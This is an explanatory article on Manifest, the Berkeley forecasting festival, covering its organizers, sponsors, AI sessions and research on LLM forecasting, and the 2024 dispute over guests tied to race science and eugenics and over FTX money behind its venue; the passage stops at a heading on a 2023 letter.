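# Manifest, the Berkeley forecasting festival: its organizers, its AI programme and the dispute over its speakers

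## What is Manifest, and who organizes it?

Manifest is a yearly festival about forecasting and prediction markets. It has taken place since September 2023 at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, California, and lasts a weekend, with talks, workshops, games and a lot of betting. Manifold, a company that runs a prediction market site, started the festival, and Manifund, a grantmaking nonprofit, joined as co-host in 2024. The best-known organizers are Austin Chen, Saul Munn and Rachel Weinberg. Prediction markets are the nominal subject, but the programme also covers AI, economics, politics and dating. In 2024, the choice of guests set off a public dispute.

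### Prediction markets and the people who like them

In a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. Suppose a share costs 30 cents and pays $1 if a certain candidate wins an election and nothing if she loses. Someone who thinks she has a 50% chance expects each share to be worth 50 cents, and so expects to gain 20 cents by buying one. Someone who thinks her chance is 10% would do better betting against her. Purchases push the price up and bets against her push it down. If the price settles at 30 cents, the market's estimate of her chance is about 30%. The Spectator gives the real example of a share in Gavin Newsom's becoming the Democratic presidential nominee in 2028, which cost 34 cents on the American site Kalshi.

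Three companies, Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold, recur in the festival's history. Works in Progress' *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024) distinguishes them by how they operate. Kalshi operates under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator. Polymarket runs on cryptocurrency. On Manifold, people bet play money called mana, and any user can write a question and open a market on it.

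Manifold used play money for legal reasons. James Grugett, one of its founders, told the 2024 festival that the original plan was for users to run their own markets and keep the trading fees as income. He expected to introduce cash prizes, through a sweepstakes scheme, within about a month. As a sign of what might come, he described a user who had put 50,000 mana into a market on whether SpaceX's Starship would survive reentry and, for the first time, had made a profit as a market's creator, worth about $1.40.

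Many of the festival's regulars come from two overlapping communities, the rationalists and effective altruism (EA). The rationalist community is the network around the website LessWrong, and it is concerned with sound reasoning and risks from AI. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, also runs Lighthaven and rents it to Manifest. EA is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good and carry them out. The organizers advertise on its online EA Forum, among other places.

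After the 2024 festival, Chen said that Manifest was "mostly not" an EA event. He guessed that 15–25% of attendees identify with EA, and said that the organizers do not market the festival as EA. He also said that he, Munn and Weinberg are all "proudly EA" and have taken the movement's best-known giving pledge. But *Forecasting Festival hosted by Manifold*, the 2023 announcement of the first Manifest, invited everyone in the forecasting, EA and LessWrong communities and promised that most people from the last two would feel at home.

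### How it began

Chen describes the founding in Manifold's *The recipe for a festival with a median score of 10/10*. On 6 May 2023 he went to a meetup at Lighthaven for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. He thought a conference there would probably be "pretty easy" to run, and asked Lightcone whether it would be possible. He credits the venue with the festival's existence. Lighthaven has many nooks and corners, and Chen thought the best part of any conference happens in the corridor.

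Chen's partner was Saul Munn, then a college freshman, whom Chen took on after two video calls and later called one of his best bets ever. They met when Munn wrote to Chen about a programme Chen was running in impact certificates, which let funders pay for a charitable project after its results are in. Chen was using the programme to look for good forecasting projects. In *Recommending Saul*, a reference for Munn, Chen writes that Munn impressed him on the first call by taking notes in a shared document and afterwards sending a list of next steps. Munn's project was OPTIC, a forecasting competition for college students, which had run its pilot in April 2023, according to a progress report on Manifund (2023).

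The two of them planned the event alone, in their spare time, until a month before it began, when it became too much work for two people. David Chee then became a third organizer, though as far as Chen could recall, nobody formally asked him. Rachel Shu filmed the talks. Brooke Bowman, who ran a festival called Vibecamp, joined as community contact and helped with much else. Chen spent about 70% of his own preparation time writing to people and pleading with them to come, beginning with writers he read obsessively. He wanted something halfway between Vibecamp and EA Global, the EA movement's main conference series. He had learned from an earlier event, Future Forum, that the sessions attendees ran themselves were often the best.

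The first Manifest ran from 22 to 24 September 2023. On the opening day, the CFTC rejected Kalshi's request to offer markets on elections, as the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, a regular guest, noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 10/30/23* (2023). The news was discouraging for attendees, who wanted such markets to become legal and ordinary.

### Four editions

About 250 people came in 2023, according to an advertisement for the second edition (Manifest, 2024). Students and employees of forecasting organizations got in free. The 152 people who filled in the feedback form gave a median score of 10 out of 10.

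The organizers aimed for 500 to 700 attendees at the second edition, held on 7–9 June 2024. A standard ticket initially cost $399 and was due to rise to $499 in mid-May, according to *Get your tickets to Manifest 2024 by May 13th* (2024), with a further rise planned for the week before the event. Students paid a separate rate, and people who wanted to give more could buy a supporter ticket. Kalshi (2024), which sponsored the event and sent a writer, reported that attendance had doubled, and James Grugett said the same at the start of his talk. Neither gave a count, but doubling the first edition's 250 would give about 500, the bottom of the organizers' target range. When asked whether they would recommend Manifest to a friend, attendees gave it an average of 9.0 out of 10.

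Manifold and Manifund hosted the festival again on 6–8 June 2025, and the fourth edition followed on 12–14 June 2026. Manifest (2026) announced the fourth edition in April, with a target of 500 to 650 people and an early-bird price for those who booked by 18 April. The target was no higher than the one for 2024. The organizers seem to have settled on a size after one year of rapid growth, and the announcement focuses instead on session quality, "well-curated attendees" and clear community guidelines.

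Since 2024, Manifest has also been the last of three consecutive events. Lightcone puts on LessOnline, a festival for writers and bloggers with its own organizers, the weekend before. Between the two festivals is Summer Camp, a loosely structured week of coworking, workshops and late-night talk around the fire. People can buy tickets to any combination of the three. The discount for buying all three was $200 in 2024 and $350 in 2026.

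### Who does what

The organizing team has changed more than the festival has. In 2024 its core members were Chen, Weinberg and Munn. Chen had co-founded both Manifold and Manifund, and was Manifund's chief executive. Weinberg, Manifund's other listed co-founder, worked there as a software engineer. Munn handled operations at Manifund and dealt with sponsors and prospective speakers. By his own count, Chen invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests, the people whom the organizers invited and advertised on the website.

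The brothers James and Stephen Grugett, who founded Manifold with Chen, have had a smaller role. Both were special guests in 2024, James gave talks at the first two editions, and Stephen invited some of the speakers. By 2025 Stephen was Manifold's chief executive.

A different group ran the 2025 edition. Manifest (2025) listed David Chee as head organizer and Chen as an adviser, but did not list Munn. It named the lead organizer only as "Rachel", who could be Rachel Weinberg or Rachel Shu, since both had worked on earlier editions.

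There is even less information about who organized the 2026 festival. The announcement listed an organizer called Winter as the contact for would-be speakers and gave a shared address for everything else. It did not name Chen or Munn, though they may still have had a part in it. Chen was still close to the festival the previous autumn, when a group of attendees staged a one-day offshoot in Washington, DC. According to *Manifest x DC After Action Report*, the Manifest team, including Chen and Chee, gave the group advice and offered to sponsor the event, and Chen lent them a ticketing system. The after action report lists Chen as the contact for anyone who wants to start another offshoot. The latest position recorded here for Munn is the job at Manifund in 2024.

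Chen now appears to work mainly on other projects. An undated funding proposal on Manifund lists him as Manifund's chief executive and a member of the core team of Mox, a members' workspace and events venue that was to serve about 150 people and host roughly one large event a month. Rachel Shu, the 2023 videographer, managed the space but has since left, according to a later grant recommendation Chen wrote on Manifund. He also still evaluates projects there.

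### What happens at the festival

Manifest borrows from the "unconference", a meeting at which participants fill the schedule themselves. Any attendee can claim a room and a time slot, even during the event. The organizers of its Washington offshoot had to work out which parts of Manifest would work at a different venue. They thought the important difference from other unconferences was the main stage, which the Manifest team schedules fully in advance. Attendees can run sessions on niche topics because there is always a prepared talk to go to, so no one depends on a particular attendee's session being good.

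Manifest's sessions cover a wide range of subjects. At 2:30 on the Friday afternoon in 2024, attendees could hear James Grugett on the future of prediction markets or join a discussion of anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact of one's own existence. Kalshi's writer also found sessions that year on the politics of banning election markets and one titled "AI Waifus Are A War Crime". A year later, Manifest's *Schedule* listed the economist Robin Hanson on whether futarchy, his proposal for governing by prediction market, could fix culture. It also listed a pitch competition for startups, a session on market-making with a trader from Susquehanna, and several talks about AI.

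Games take up much of the remaining time. The sample day for 2023 included a contest in rough numerical estimation, "speed friending", and a murder mystery that ran until midnight and had a small prediction market attached. That year's festival, the first, also had a wrestling match, and the 2025 festival had a poker tournament with former professionals. The Friday night market is free and open to the public. People there have traded skills, books and, once, the right to choose a baby's middle name. By 2025, a career fair ran alongside the market.

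Attendees also bet on the festival itself. In the first year, Manifold carried a market on whether there would be an orgy. *NYT on the Manifest forecasting conference* excerpts an article by Kevin Roose of the New York Times, who found the odds at 28% when he arrived and 47% on the second day. They reached 100% on the third day, after an orgy had taken place. The 2025 website showed a market next to each notable guest on whether that person would attend. The market for Nate Silver, the election forecaster, finished at 100%, and the one for the author Michael Lewis finished at 0%.

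The betting has a serious purpose. It makes people say exactly what they disagree about, and they lose something, if only mana, when they are wrong. The Washington organizers wanted this effect, so they recruited regular Manifold users who would turn an argument into a market by habit. They also opened a market on what might go wrong on the day. One participant added "Fire!" and bid it up, and other traders bid it back down.

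### Who pays for it

Ticket sales and corporate sponsors pay for Manifest. Chen wrote in 2024 that all its money up to then had come from those two sources and none from EA funders, as part of his argument that Manifest is not an EA event. Prediction market companies have been prominent sponsors. Kalshi was a sponsor in both of the first two years, and its co-founder Luana Lopes Lara was a featured guest in 2024. In 2025 Polymarket was the headline sponsor, with Kalshi and the newsletter platform Substack one tier below. The organizers sell sponsorship partly as a way to recruit, and say that attendees have found jobs through Manifest.

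So the companies whose products the festival celebrates also helped pay for it. This had ended by June 2026. WIRED reported that Kalshi and Polymarket were both absent from that year's festival and that attendees were worried about sports betting.

The companies' trading figures help explain the worry. Enthusiasts had argued for decades that if more people bet, prices would become more accurate and the public would gain a new kind of foresight. More people did bet, and monthly trading grew from millions of dollars to billions. But in a later *Mantic Monday* column, Astral Codex Ten put sport at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, and Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), by a self-described longtime optimist, put Kalshi's share at roughly 90%. Most of that money is not bet on questions about wars, elections or new technology, which people at the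 first Manifest had hoped markets would help to answer.

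## How much of the programme is about AI, and what is said there?

Roughly one in eight entries on the 2024 schedule was about AI. The festival's official description, which has always been loose, did not single out AI. Weinberg (2024), in *Manifesting Manifest*, recalls that the organizers described the first festival as being about prediction markets and forecasting, "but then it covered a bunch of other random stuff". For the second, they settled on the description "predictions, markets, and mechanisms".

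### Counting the sessions

Manifest's 2024 schedule has 210 entries, of which 28 (13%) are about AI. Of these, 21 have AI or language models in the title. The other seven do not, including two discussions of *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the next decade of AI that Leopold Aschenbrenner published the week of the festival.

This count includes entries whose title or description made AI the main subject. It also includes an interview with Ajeya Cotra that had no description, because she is known for forecasting AI. It excludes a talk on Anthropic's internal prediction market, since its subject was the market. Some entries are borderline, such as a workshop on prose style that compared human writing with a language model's.

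The total of 210 includes meals, yoga and 14 entries for the party game Blood on the Clocktower, so AI's share of the talks was higher than 13%. Between 10 a.m. and 5 p.m. on the Saturday, three of the six talks at Rat Park, one of the main stages, were about AI.

Attendees supplied much of the AI material. *Why so many "racists" at Manifest?* (Chen 2024) lists the 57 speakers featured on the festival's 2024 website, and people not on that list ran 15 of the 28 AI sessions.

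There is no comparable figure for 2025, because the organizers put the full schedule in an app for attendees. Four of the 16 items in the public preview were about AI, but that share is a better guide to what the organizers thought would attract people than to the programme as a whole. Too little information about 2026 is public to make any count.

### The AI guests

The table below gives the main AI guests and their fields. The 2023 names come from Manifest's *Special Guests*, and the 2025 names come from Manifest's website for that year, which distinguished people who had said they would attend from those with "good odds" of attending. The last column covers only the 2024 schedule and the sessions known from 2025.

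| Guest | Field | Year listed | Known session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI researcher and writer | 2023, 2024 | Auction of his hat and tie (2024) |
| Katja Grace | Lead researcher, AI Impacts | 2023, 2024 | None |
| Robert Miles | AI safety researcher and YouTuber | 2023, 2024, 2025 (good odds) | None |
| Matthew Barnett | Researcher, Epoch AI | 2023 | None |
| Ajeya Cotra | AI forecasting and risk | 2024 | Interview (2024) |
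| Joe Carlsmith | Senior researcher, Open Philanthropy | 2024, 2025 | None |
| Nate Soares | AI risk, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2024, 2025 (good odds) | Debate (2025) |
| Ben Mann | Anthropic | 2024 | Talk (2024) |
| Dan Schwarz | Chief executive, FutureSearch | 2024 | Demonstration and panel (2024) |
| Danny Halawi | Forecasting with language models | 2024 | Talk (2024) |
| Holly Elmore | PauseAI US | 2024 | Debate (2024) |
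| Brian Chau | Alliance for the Future | 2024 | Debate (2024) |
| Emmett Shear | Co-founder of Twitch, later chief executive of Softmax | 2023, 2025 | Debate (2025) |
| Roon | OpenAI | 2025 | Panel on writing (2025) |
| Noam Brown | AI reasoning, OpenAI | 2025 (good odds) | Talk (2025) |
| Sholto Douglas | Anthropic | 2025 (good odds) | Session on hiring (2025) |

Carlsmith, Soares, Grace and Miles were on the 2024 guest list but had no session under their names. Yudkowsky, probably the best-known of the AI guests, appears on the schedule only for the auction. They may still have joined other people's discussions. Chen says that he wanted guests who were "warm, kind and gracious", and gives Grace and Carlsmith as examples. Manifest's 2024 website also lists Soares among the festival's financial supporters.

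The four AI specialists on the 2023 guest list were researchers and writers from outside the big AI companies. By 2025 the list included several people from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Pause or accelerate?

At noon on the Saturday of the 2024 festival, Holly Elmore and Brian Chau debated whether to slow down or speed up AI development. Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Chau ran Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group that opposed restrictions on AI. They were each to try to win over the audience, but also to look for points of agreement. The debate was at the same time as Cotra's interview.

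Chen set up the debate because he was "quite uncertain" which side was right and knew people on both. He describes the choice as one between a pause and "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, the view that faster technological progress is good for humanity and that attempts to slow it do more harm than good. Chen had read Chau's newsletter since before Alliance for the Future existed. He was connected to Elmore's side through Manifund, which was the fiscal sponsor of PauseAI US. A fiscal sponsor is an established nonprofit that lets a project raise and spend money under the nonprofit's legal status.

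Little is on record about what the two said that day, but the general arguments are familiar. People who want a pause point out that nobody knows how to make sure that an AI much more capable than humans will do what its developers intend. Companies are improving their systems faster than researchers are learning to control them, and a serious enough mistake might be irreversible. They conclude that governments should stop companies from training more powerful models until safety research catches up.

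Accelerationists reply that if AI would speed up medical research, people will die during a pause who would otherwise have lived. They add that enforcing a pause would require governments to control who may use large amounts of computing power, and that governments might not give up that control afterwards.

Elmore had discussed several objections to a pause a little over three months earlier, in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting* (2024). One was "hardware overhang", the concern that chips would keep improving during a pause, so developers could train a far more powerful model as soon as it ended. Progress would then come in one jump, leaving less time to notice problems. Another objection was that China might continue while American companies paused.

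I think the two most important questions here are how likely a catastrophe is without a pause and whether a pause would hold in every country that matters. Forecasters can try to estimate both probabilities.

### Why the numbers don't settle it

Right after the debate, Josh Rosenberg, Scott Alexander and the facilitator Misha Glouberman held a session on why people disagree so much about AI risk. Rosenberg runs the Forecasting Research Institute, which had organized a tournament where participants tried to persuade each other about threats to humanity's survival. It had also brought together people with opposing views on AI to work out where they differed. According to the session's description on Manifest's schedule, neither project seemed to change anyone's opinion much, and some smart people remained sure that the risk was high while others remained sure it was low.

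Prediction markets are not much help in estimating the chance that humanity will die out. They work because people who are right make money, but nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. Someone who thinks extinction is likely has little reason to push the price up, so a low price is weak evidence that the risk is low.

Daniel Filan, who also interviewed Cotra, gave a talk on a possible solution to a similar problem in law. A company can't pay damages for human extinction, since nobody would be left to sue, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it from taking that risk. Filan wanted punitive damages for smaller AI accidents that were, in some sense, near misses. This would give developers a financial reason to prevent the kind of failure that could end in catastrophe. He drew on proposals by Robin Hanson and Gabriel Weil and planned to discuss the "kinks". One difficulty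 is how a court would decide that an accident that harmed a few people had nearly killed everyone.

Other speakers covered what AI companies were already doing. Ben Mann presented Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out levels of safety measures. The company tests its models for dangerous capabilities to decide which level applies. The next day, Joshua Clymer argued that such tests are harder to design than people might think, because it is difficult to predict an AI's real-world effects from its score. He wanted forecasters to help with this.

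### Can AI do the forecasting?

Danny Halawi's talk was about whether language models were about to become better forecasters than humans. He answered in June 2024 that they were increasingly competitive but not yet better.

The talk followed a 2024 paper, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, in which Halawi, Zhang and colleagues built a system to forecast real events. They tested it on questions resolved after the model's training data ended, so that it could not remember the answers. They compared forecasts by Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.3 squared, or 0.09. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

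Josh Morrison, a health policy advocate, discussed the results in a talk on the Sunday. His slides, *A Predictive Revolution?* (Morrison, 2024), give scores of 0.179 for the system and 0.149 for the human crowd, where lower is better. The system therefore had about 70% of the crowd's advantage over someone who always forecasts 50%. It matched the crowd when it answered only new questions with very uncertain outcomes and plenty of sources.

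Morrison also described a study that averaged the forecasts of twelve models on 31 questions. The models scored 0.20 and the human crowd 0.19, which is statistically similar, though 31 questions are too few to rule out a real difference. In another of his examples, language models told real research abstracts from altered ones with 81% accuracy, compared with 63% for neuroscientists, but this is a different task from predicting future events.

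Morrison concluded from these results that good forecasts would soon be fast and abundant, even "too cheap to meter". He suggested that the Food and Drug Administration could train a model on its records of past drug applications, approve new drugs when the predicted results were good enough, and then check the predictions against patients' outcomes. He acknowledged that this would be poor at ruling out placebo effects. He also warned that very accurate prediction of human behaviour could make coercion easier.

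*LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* presented a system as better than the human crowd, and Halawi later ran its code on 324 new questions. As quoted in *ai forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion on LessWrong, he found that the system did worse than the crowd, scoring 0.195 against 0.141, where lower is better. Another participant explained that hindsight can affect such tests because articles that turned out to be wrong tend to disappear or sink in search results, so a model that searches for old news will mostly find the articles that were right.

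One way around this is to have models forecast events that haven't happened yet. At the 2024 festival, Metaculus, a forecasting site, announced a tournament for AI forecasters with $120,000 in prizes. Its staff ran a workshop where people could start building a bot, and held office hours the next day for anyone stuck. Dan Schwarz demonstrated FutureSearch, a research tool that was meant to give better answers the more time and money a user spent.

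All these results are now out of date. AI models in December 2026 are far more capable than the ones Halawi tested, and his scores don't show how today's models compare with the best human forecasters. Researchers have kept making the comparison. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), for instance, used two quarters of data from a Metaculus tournament.

### The 2025 and 2026 festivals

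In 2025, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic and Ben Cohen of Substack discussed how AI was changing hiring in the technology industry. Noam Brown gave a talk on teaching language models to reason, and Scott Alexander gave one called "Forecasting Transformative AI Using The Book Of Revelation". Nate Soares and Emmett Shear had a session that Manifest advertised as a "Fight About AI". Roon and Scott Alexander joined the essayist Gwern Branwen and the novelist Alexander Wales to talk about writing and "slop", meaning low-quality AI output.

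These titles suggest that AI had become a practical matter for attendees as well as something to forecast, though few details of what the speakers said are public. The 2026 festival still had sessions on an older worry, the odds that AI will kill everyone.

### Has any of this affected work on AI?

Manifest brings together people who build AI, people who fear it and people who bet on it, but its effects are harder to show. The clearest case is the Metaculus tournament, which gained publicity and perhaps some entrants from the festival. Metaculus had already planned the tournament and had the prize money, so the tournament itself was not a result of the festival.

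Some sessions were meant to produce forecasting questions. Shri Samson's group set out to turn the claims in *Situational Awareness* into questions for forecasting sites. Ozzie Gooen, who develops forecasting software, wanted his group to write a shared list of questions on AI strategy, such as how likely the government was to nationalize OpenAI by any given date in the next 20 years. It isn't clear whether anyone used the questions afterwards.

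At another 2024 session, Owain Evans, an AI researcher, led a half-hour discussion of an idea that did catch on: training a language model only on text from before a certain date. Researchers could test whether a model trained on data up to 2019 predicted Covid-19, or whether one trained on data up to 1900 reinvented quantum mechanics. Evans developed the idea in a talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*, and in April 2026 Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, released a model trained on text from before 1931. They credit Evans with the word "vintage", but there is no sign that the project began at Manifest.

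Manifund also co-hosts The Curve, a conference about AI. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025) announced that year's event for October at Lighthaven. The Curve shares a host and a venue with Manifest, so some influence is plausible, but this doesn't show that one event grew out of the other.

As for hiring, the organizers have not publicly linked the festival to any particular hire at an AI company.

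## What happened at Manifest 2024, and what was reported about it?

On 16 June 2024, a week after the second festival ended, the Guardian published an article by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston about the people Manifest had invited and the funding of its venue. An attendee who was already drafting a critical review then posted it pseudonymously on the EA Forum as *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets* (2024). The reviewer thought that the article had flaws but was right about the guests. More than 200 comments followed, some from the organizers, and many were about what words like "eugenics" and "racist" should mean.

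### Race science, eugenics and embryo screening

Critics use the terms "race science" and "scientific racism" for claims that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. Some people who hold such views call them "human biodiversity" (HBD), which critics consider a euphemism.

Eugenics is the attempt to improve the genes of future generations. In the twentieth century, several governments pursued it by sterilizing people against their will, and Nazi Germany also murdered disabled people. Some philosophers now use the term "liberal eugenics" to mean choices that parents make freely about their own children's genes.

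Polygenic embryo screening is one of those choices. Couples who use IVF often have several embryos. A laboratory reads the DNA of each one and adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to get a score for a trait such as the risk of heart disease. The parents can use the scores to decide which embryo to implant. Selecting for intelligence in the same way is more controversial.

Whether embryo screening belongs with the rest depends partly on what was wrong with eugenics. If it was the coercion, screening is different because the parents make the choice. Screening also doesn't require any belief about race, since the embryos being compared would be siblings. Weinberg took this view in the comments on the review, writing that embryo selection has "nothing to do with race". But if the problem was ranking people by their genes, selecting embryos for intelligence looks like a milder form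 of it.

The reviewer grouped the topics because they seemed to attract the same people. The reviewer did not object to wanting "healthier and smarter babies", but counted the guests they were worried about under a single label, "eugenics/HBD".

### The disputed guests

Six special guests drew most of the criticism connected with race or genetics: Richard Hanania, Jonathan Anomaly, Razib Khan, Stephen Hsu, and Simone and Malcolm Collins.

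Hanania, a political writer, was the most disputed speaker. In the early 2010s he wrote white-nationalist commentary under a pseudonym, and HuffPost catalogued it in August 2023. He has since apologized. In *My Journey Out of Extremism*, he describes how he became a "small-l liberal".

Some critics doubt that Hanania has changed as much as he says. They often cite his tweet about the arrest of Daniel Penny over the death of Jordan Neely, a Black man, on the New York subway. Hanania wrote that "these people are animals", whether they harassed passengers or wore suits, and many readers took him to mean Black people. When a commenter on *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* asked him about it, he replied that he had meant "criminals and those who are apologists for crimes", and that he had been emotional and had not thought before posting. Some people in the discussion accepted this, but others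 thought that someone with his history should not get the benefit of the doubt, and asked why he had not deleted the tweet.

Anomaly is a philosopher who has taught at Duke and Penn. Wilson and Winston called him a eugenicist. He uses the word "eugenics" himself, including in the title of his paper "Defending Eugenics". Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), an attendee's reply to the Guardian, explains that he means voluntary choices, such as screening embryos or choosing a spouse for traits one wants in one's children. It complains that many readers would take "eugenicist" to mean "Nazi". According to a commenter on the EA Forum, however, the Guardian article did mention Anomaly's phrase "liberal, non-coercive eugenics".

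Khan writes about genetics. Wilson and Winston criticized him for publishing in Taki's Magazine, a right-wing webzine, and for a letter he once wrote to VDare, a white-nationalist site. Quillette's writer objected that these complaints were about where Khan had published, and that Wilson and Winston's article cited nothing objectionable he had said.

The Guardian article mentioned protests against Hsu, a physicist. The anonymous reviewer thought Hsu sympathized with some HBD beliefs but did not include him in their count of guests. Another commenter, who disliked some of the festival's more provocative guests, saw Hsu as a genuinely curious academic whose interests were bound to get him into trouble.

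The Collinses are a married couple who campaign for people to have more children. Critics associate them with eugenics. Weinberg said that they "simply do not hold racist views" and that, as far as she could tell, they were inflammatory online as a strategy. She also found them generous and friendly in person.

### The Guardian article and the FTX money

Wilson and Winston made a second claim, about Lighthaven. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, went bankrupt in November 2022. Its estate wanted $5 million back from Lightcone and related organizations to help repay the people FTX owed. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* summarizes the estate's allegation that this money had helped to buy the former hotel that became Lighthaven.

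Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, denied this. He said that about $4 million of the total was grants, mostly for Lightcone's offices, LessWrong and a forum for AI safety research. Lightcone had spent almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed.

The other $1 million was a deposit that FTX had put up on Lightcone's behalf, held in escrow by a third party while the sale went through. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy a week later, before the escrow company had managed to return the money. If Habryka is right, FTX temporarily helped finance the purchase but did not pay for the building.

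Lightcone offered the estate a settlement that Habryka described as a large part of its assets and cash. The estate turned it down without making a counteroffer and sued. Habryka also admitted that he had left some of the estate's messages unanswered in 2023 on the advice of lawyers, which he now thought was "kind of a mistake". He was writing while the suit was pending and planned to fight it, so his account does not cover how the claim ended or whether Lightcone had to repay anything.

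The Guardian article also contained smaller errors, according to its critics. Quillette's writer pointed out that it wrongly called Manifund a prediction market. The same reply lists four objections that Habryka had made on Twitter:

- FTX money did not pay for Lighthaven.
- Habryka was not the registered agent of the company that owns the property.
- That company belonged to the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that was also Lightcone's fiscal sponsor, and not to Lightcone itself.
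- The reporters said that he had not answered their request for comment, but he had never received one.

The Guardian took nearly two days to make corrections, though Quillette's writer does not specify which points it changed.

These mistakes are a good reason to be careful with the article's account of the money. They have little bearing on its account of the guests, because Manifest's organizers chose the guests and Lightcone only rented them the venue. Someone could accept all of Habryka's corrections and still object to the guest list, as the anonymous reviewer did.

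### What attendees saw and heard

The reviewer went to LessOnline, Summer Camp and Manifest, and enjoyed most of it. They found people "extremely friendly" and said they would probably go again. But they also described a group of attendees who were interested in race science and who tested how new acquaintances reacted before sharing their own views. Some would mention an interest in "demographics", for example, or use a slur.

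A volunteer at Manifest said that he had seen much of the same behaviour, and that he would not have gone if he had known that scientific racism and eugenics were acceptable topics there. He also said that every interaction he had with the organizers was very positive.

A Black attendee gave a more mixed account. They had almost stayed away because of Hanania, but their interest in the festival outweighed their disagreement with him. They walked past someone asking Hanania why minorities "perform so poorly in so many domains", which "did not feel great". But many of the "edgy" people were very nice to them, and they felt fine afterwards. They added that many people would not have felt fine, and that it wasn't satisfying to conclude that such people didn't belong at Manifest.

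Other attendees noticed little or none of this. Nathan Young, who went to LessOnline and Manifest, said he had hardly heard any racist opinions and had expected the events to be slightly edgier. Holly Elmore experienced no racism, but she had been to only one session, her own debate, and thought the people in question might just not have approached her. Ozzie Gooen concentrated on the forecasting sessions and believed he had missed almost all of what the reviewer described.

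These people could all be right, because each attendee heard only a small part of what was said at Manifest, which had many sessions at once and which Saul Munn described as a 600-person event. If the reviewer was right that people gauged how receptive others were before talking about race, anyone who seemed unreceptive would have heard less of it. This makes it hard to say how common such talk was. The reviewer guessed that more than 10% of attendees were curious about HBD or would join a discussion of it, but warned readers to treat the figure with a lot of caution.

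People who discussed HBD also did not necessarily believe in it. One commenter said they had started some of the conversations about it at LessOnline and considered many HBD claims junk.

### The programme, private conversations and Yarvin's party

The organizers had the most control over the official programme, for which they chose the special guests and arranged many of the largest sessions. Attendees ran other sessions. Hanania was a special guest but gave no talk in 2024. Anomaly, Khan and the Collinses all had sessions on the Saturday, as did Gene Smith, another special guest, who writes about genetic enhancement.

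The disputed guests took up a small part of the programme but drew good audiences, judging by the sign-ups shown on the online schedule. Smith's session had 86 sign-ups, the most in its time slot. Khan's had 76, Anomaly's 60 and the Collinses' 57, and each came second in its slot. Together the four had 279, about 4% of the roughly 7,000 sign-ups for the whole festival. That total includes meals and parties, so their share of sign-ups for talks was higher. Sign-ups were public, and for that reason the reviewer went to some of the sessions without signing up.

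The organizers could set rules of conduct and remove people who broke them, but they had less control over private conversations late at night. Chen said that he had not witnessed anything close to unacceptable himself, and that he considered one of the slurs the reviewer mentioned unacceptable.

Curtis Yarvin, a writer who opposes democracy, was neither a guest nor an attendee at Manifest, but he invited people from the event to a party at his house. The reviewer said the party drew almost everyone they would have called "vaguely racist" at the three events, except the most overt, along with many people who were probably just curious. The reviewer thought the talk about race was only slightly worse than what they had heard after midnight at Manifest, but hostility to trans people was much more noticeable.

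The party is some evidence of who came to Berkeley that week. The organizers did not invite Yarvin or host the party, so it is much weaker evidence of what they wanted.

### How many guests?

In *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?*, Chen discussed seven of the 57 advertised guests (about 12%) as controversial: the six above and Brian Chau. Chau was there for the AI debate with Elmore, and without him the share is about 11%. He arguably still counts, because Wilson and Winston criticized his comments on race and sex, and Weinberg herself found some of his writing on those subjects needlessly inflammatory.

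The reviewer's count of eight covers both LessOnline and Manifest, so it can't be divided by 57. One commenter similarly divided eight by about 60 to get 13%. Another commenter said the whole series, including Summer Camp, had more than 70 invited speakers, which would make eight at most about 11%. The reviewer did not name the eight, and left out Hsu, one of Chen's seven, so the two lists differ even though the percentages are close.

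These percentages measure how common the disputed guests were, which is only part of what critics objected to. A few well-known guests can affect who buys a ticket, and the reviewer believed these guests had attracted a significant number of attendees who came mainly for the controversial topics.

### What the feedback form can and can't show

Of about 600 attendees, 234 filled in the feedback form, giving the festival an average score of 9.0 out of 10. Fifteen of them named other attendees, edgy people or the mix of people as the worst thing about Manifest. Chen said two described interactions he considered unacceptable.

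Two complaints out of 234 is under 1%, but the real number of bad experiences was probably higher. About 60% of attendees did not fill in the form, and those who did had to raise the subject unprompted. Even the anonymous reviewer had not mentioned it on theirs, as far as they could remember.

The form also went only to attendees. Its average score of 9.0 is good evidence that most respondents had a good time, but it doesn't measure how many people stayed away because of the guest list. At least a few people did so. A professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank wrote that he would normally be very enthusiastic about Manifest but did not attend because of guests like Hanania. Another commenter, who had ranked among the top 25 forecasters on Metaculus for a couple of years, said they would never go to a conference where a "scientific racist" gave a talk.

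## How did the organizers defend the invitations, and what are the replies?

The argument over Manifest's guests began before the first festival. On 1 September 2023, three weeks before it opened, Austin Chen wrote to a speaker who had withdrawn because Richard Hanania was invited. HuffPost had documented Hanania's old white-nationalist writing the month before. In the letter, which Manifold (2023) published, Chen made much of the case that the organizers repeated in 2024, when many more people objected.

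### The 2023 letter

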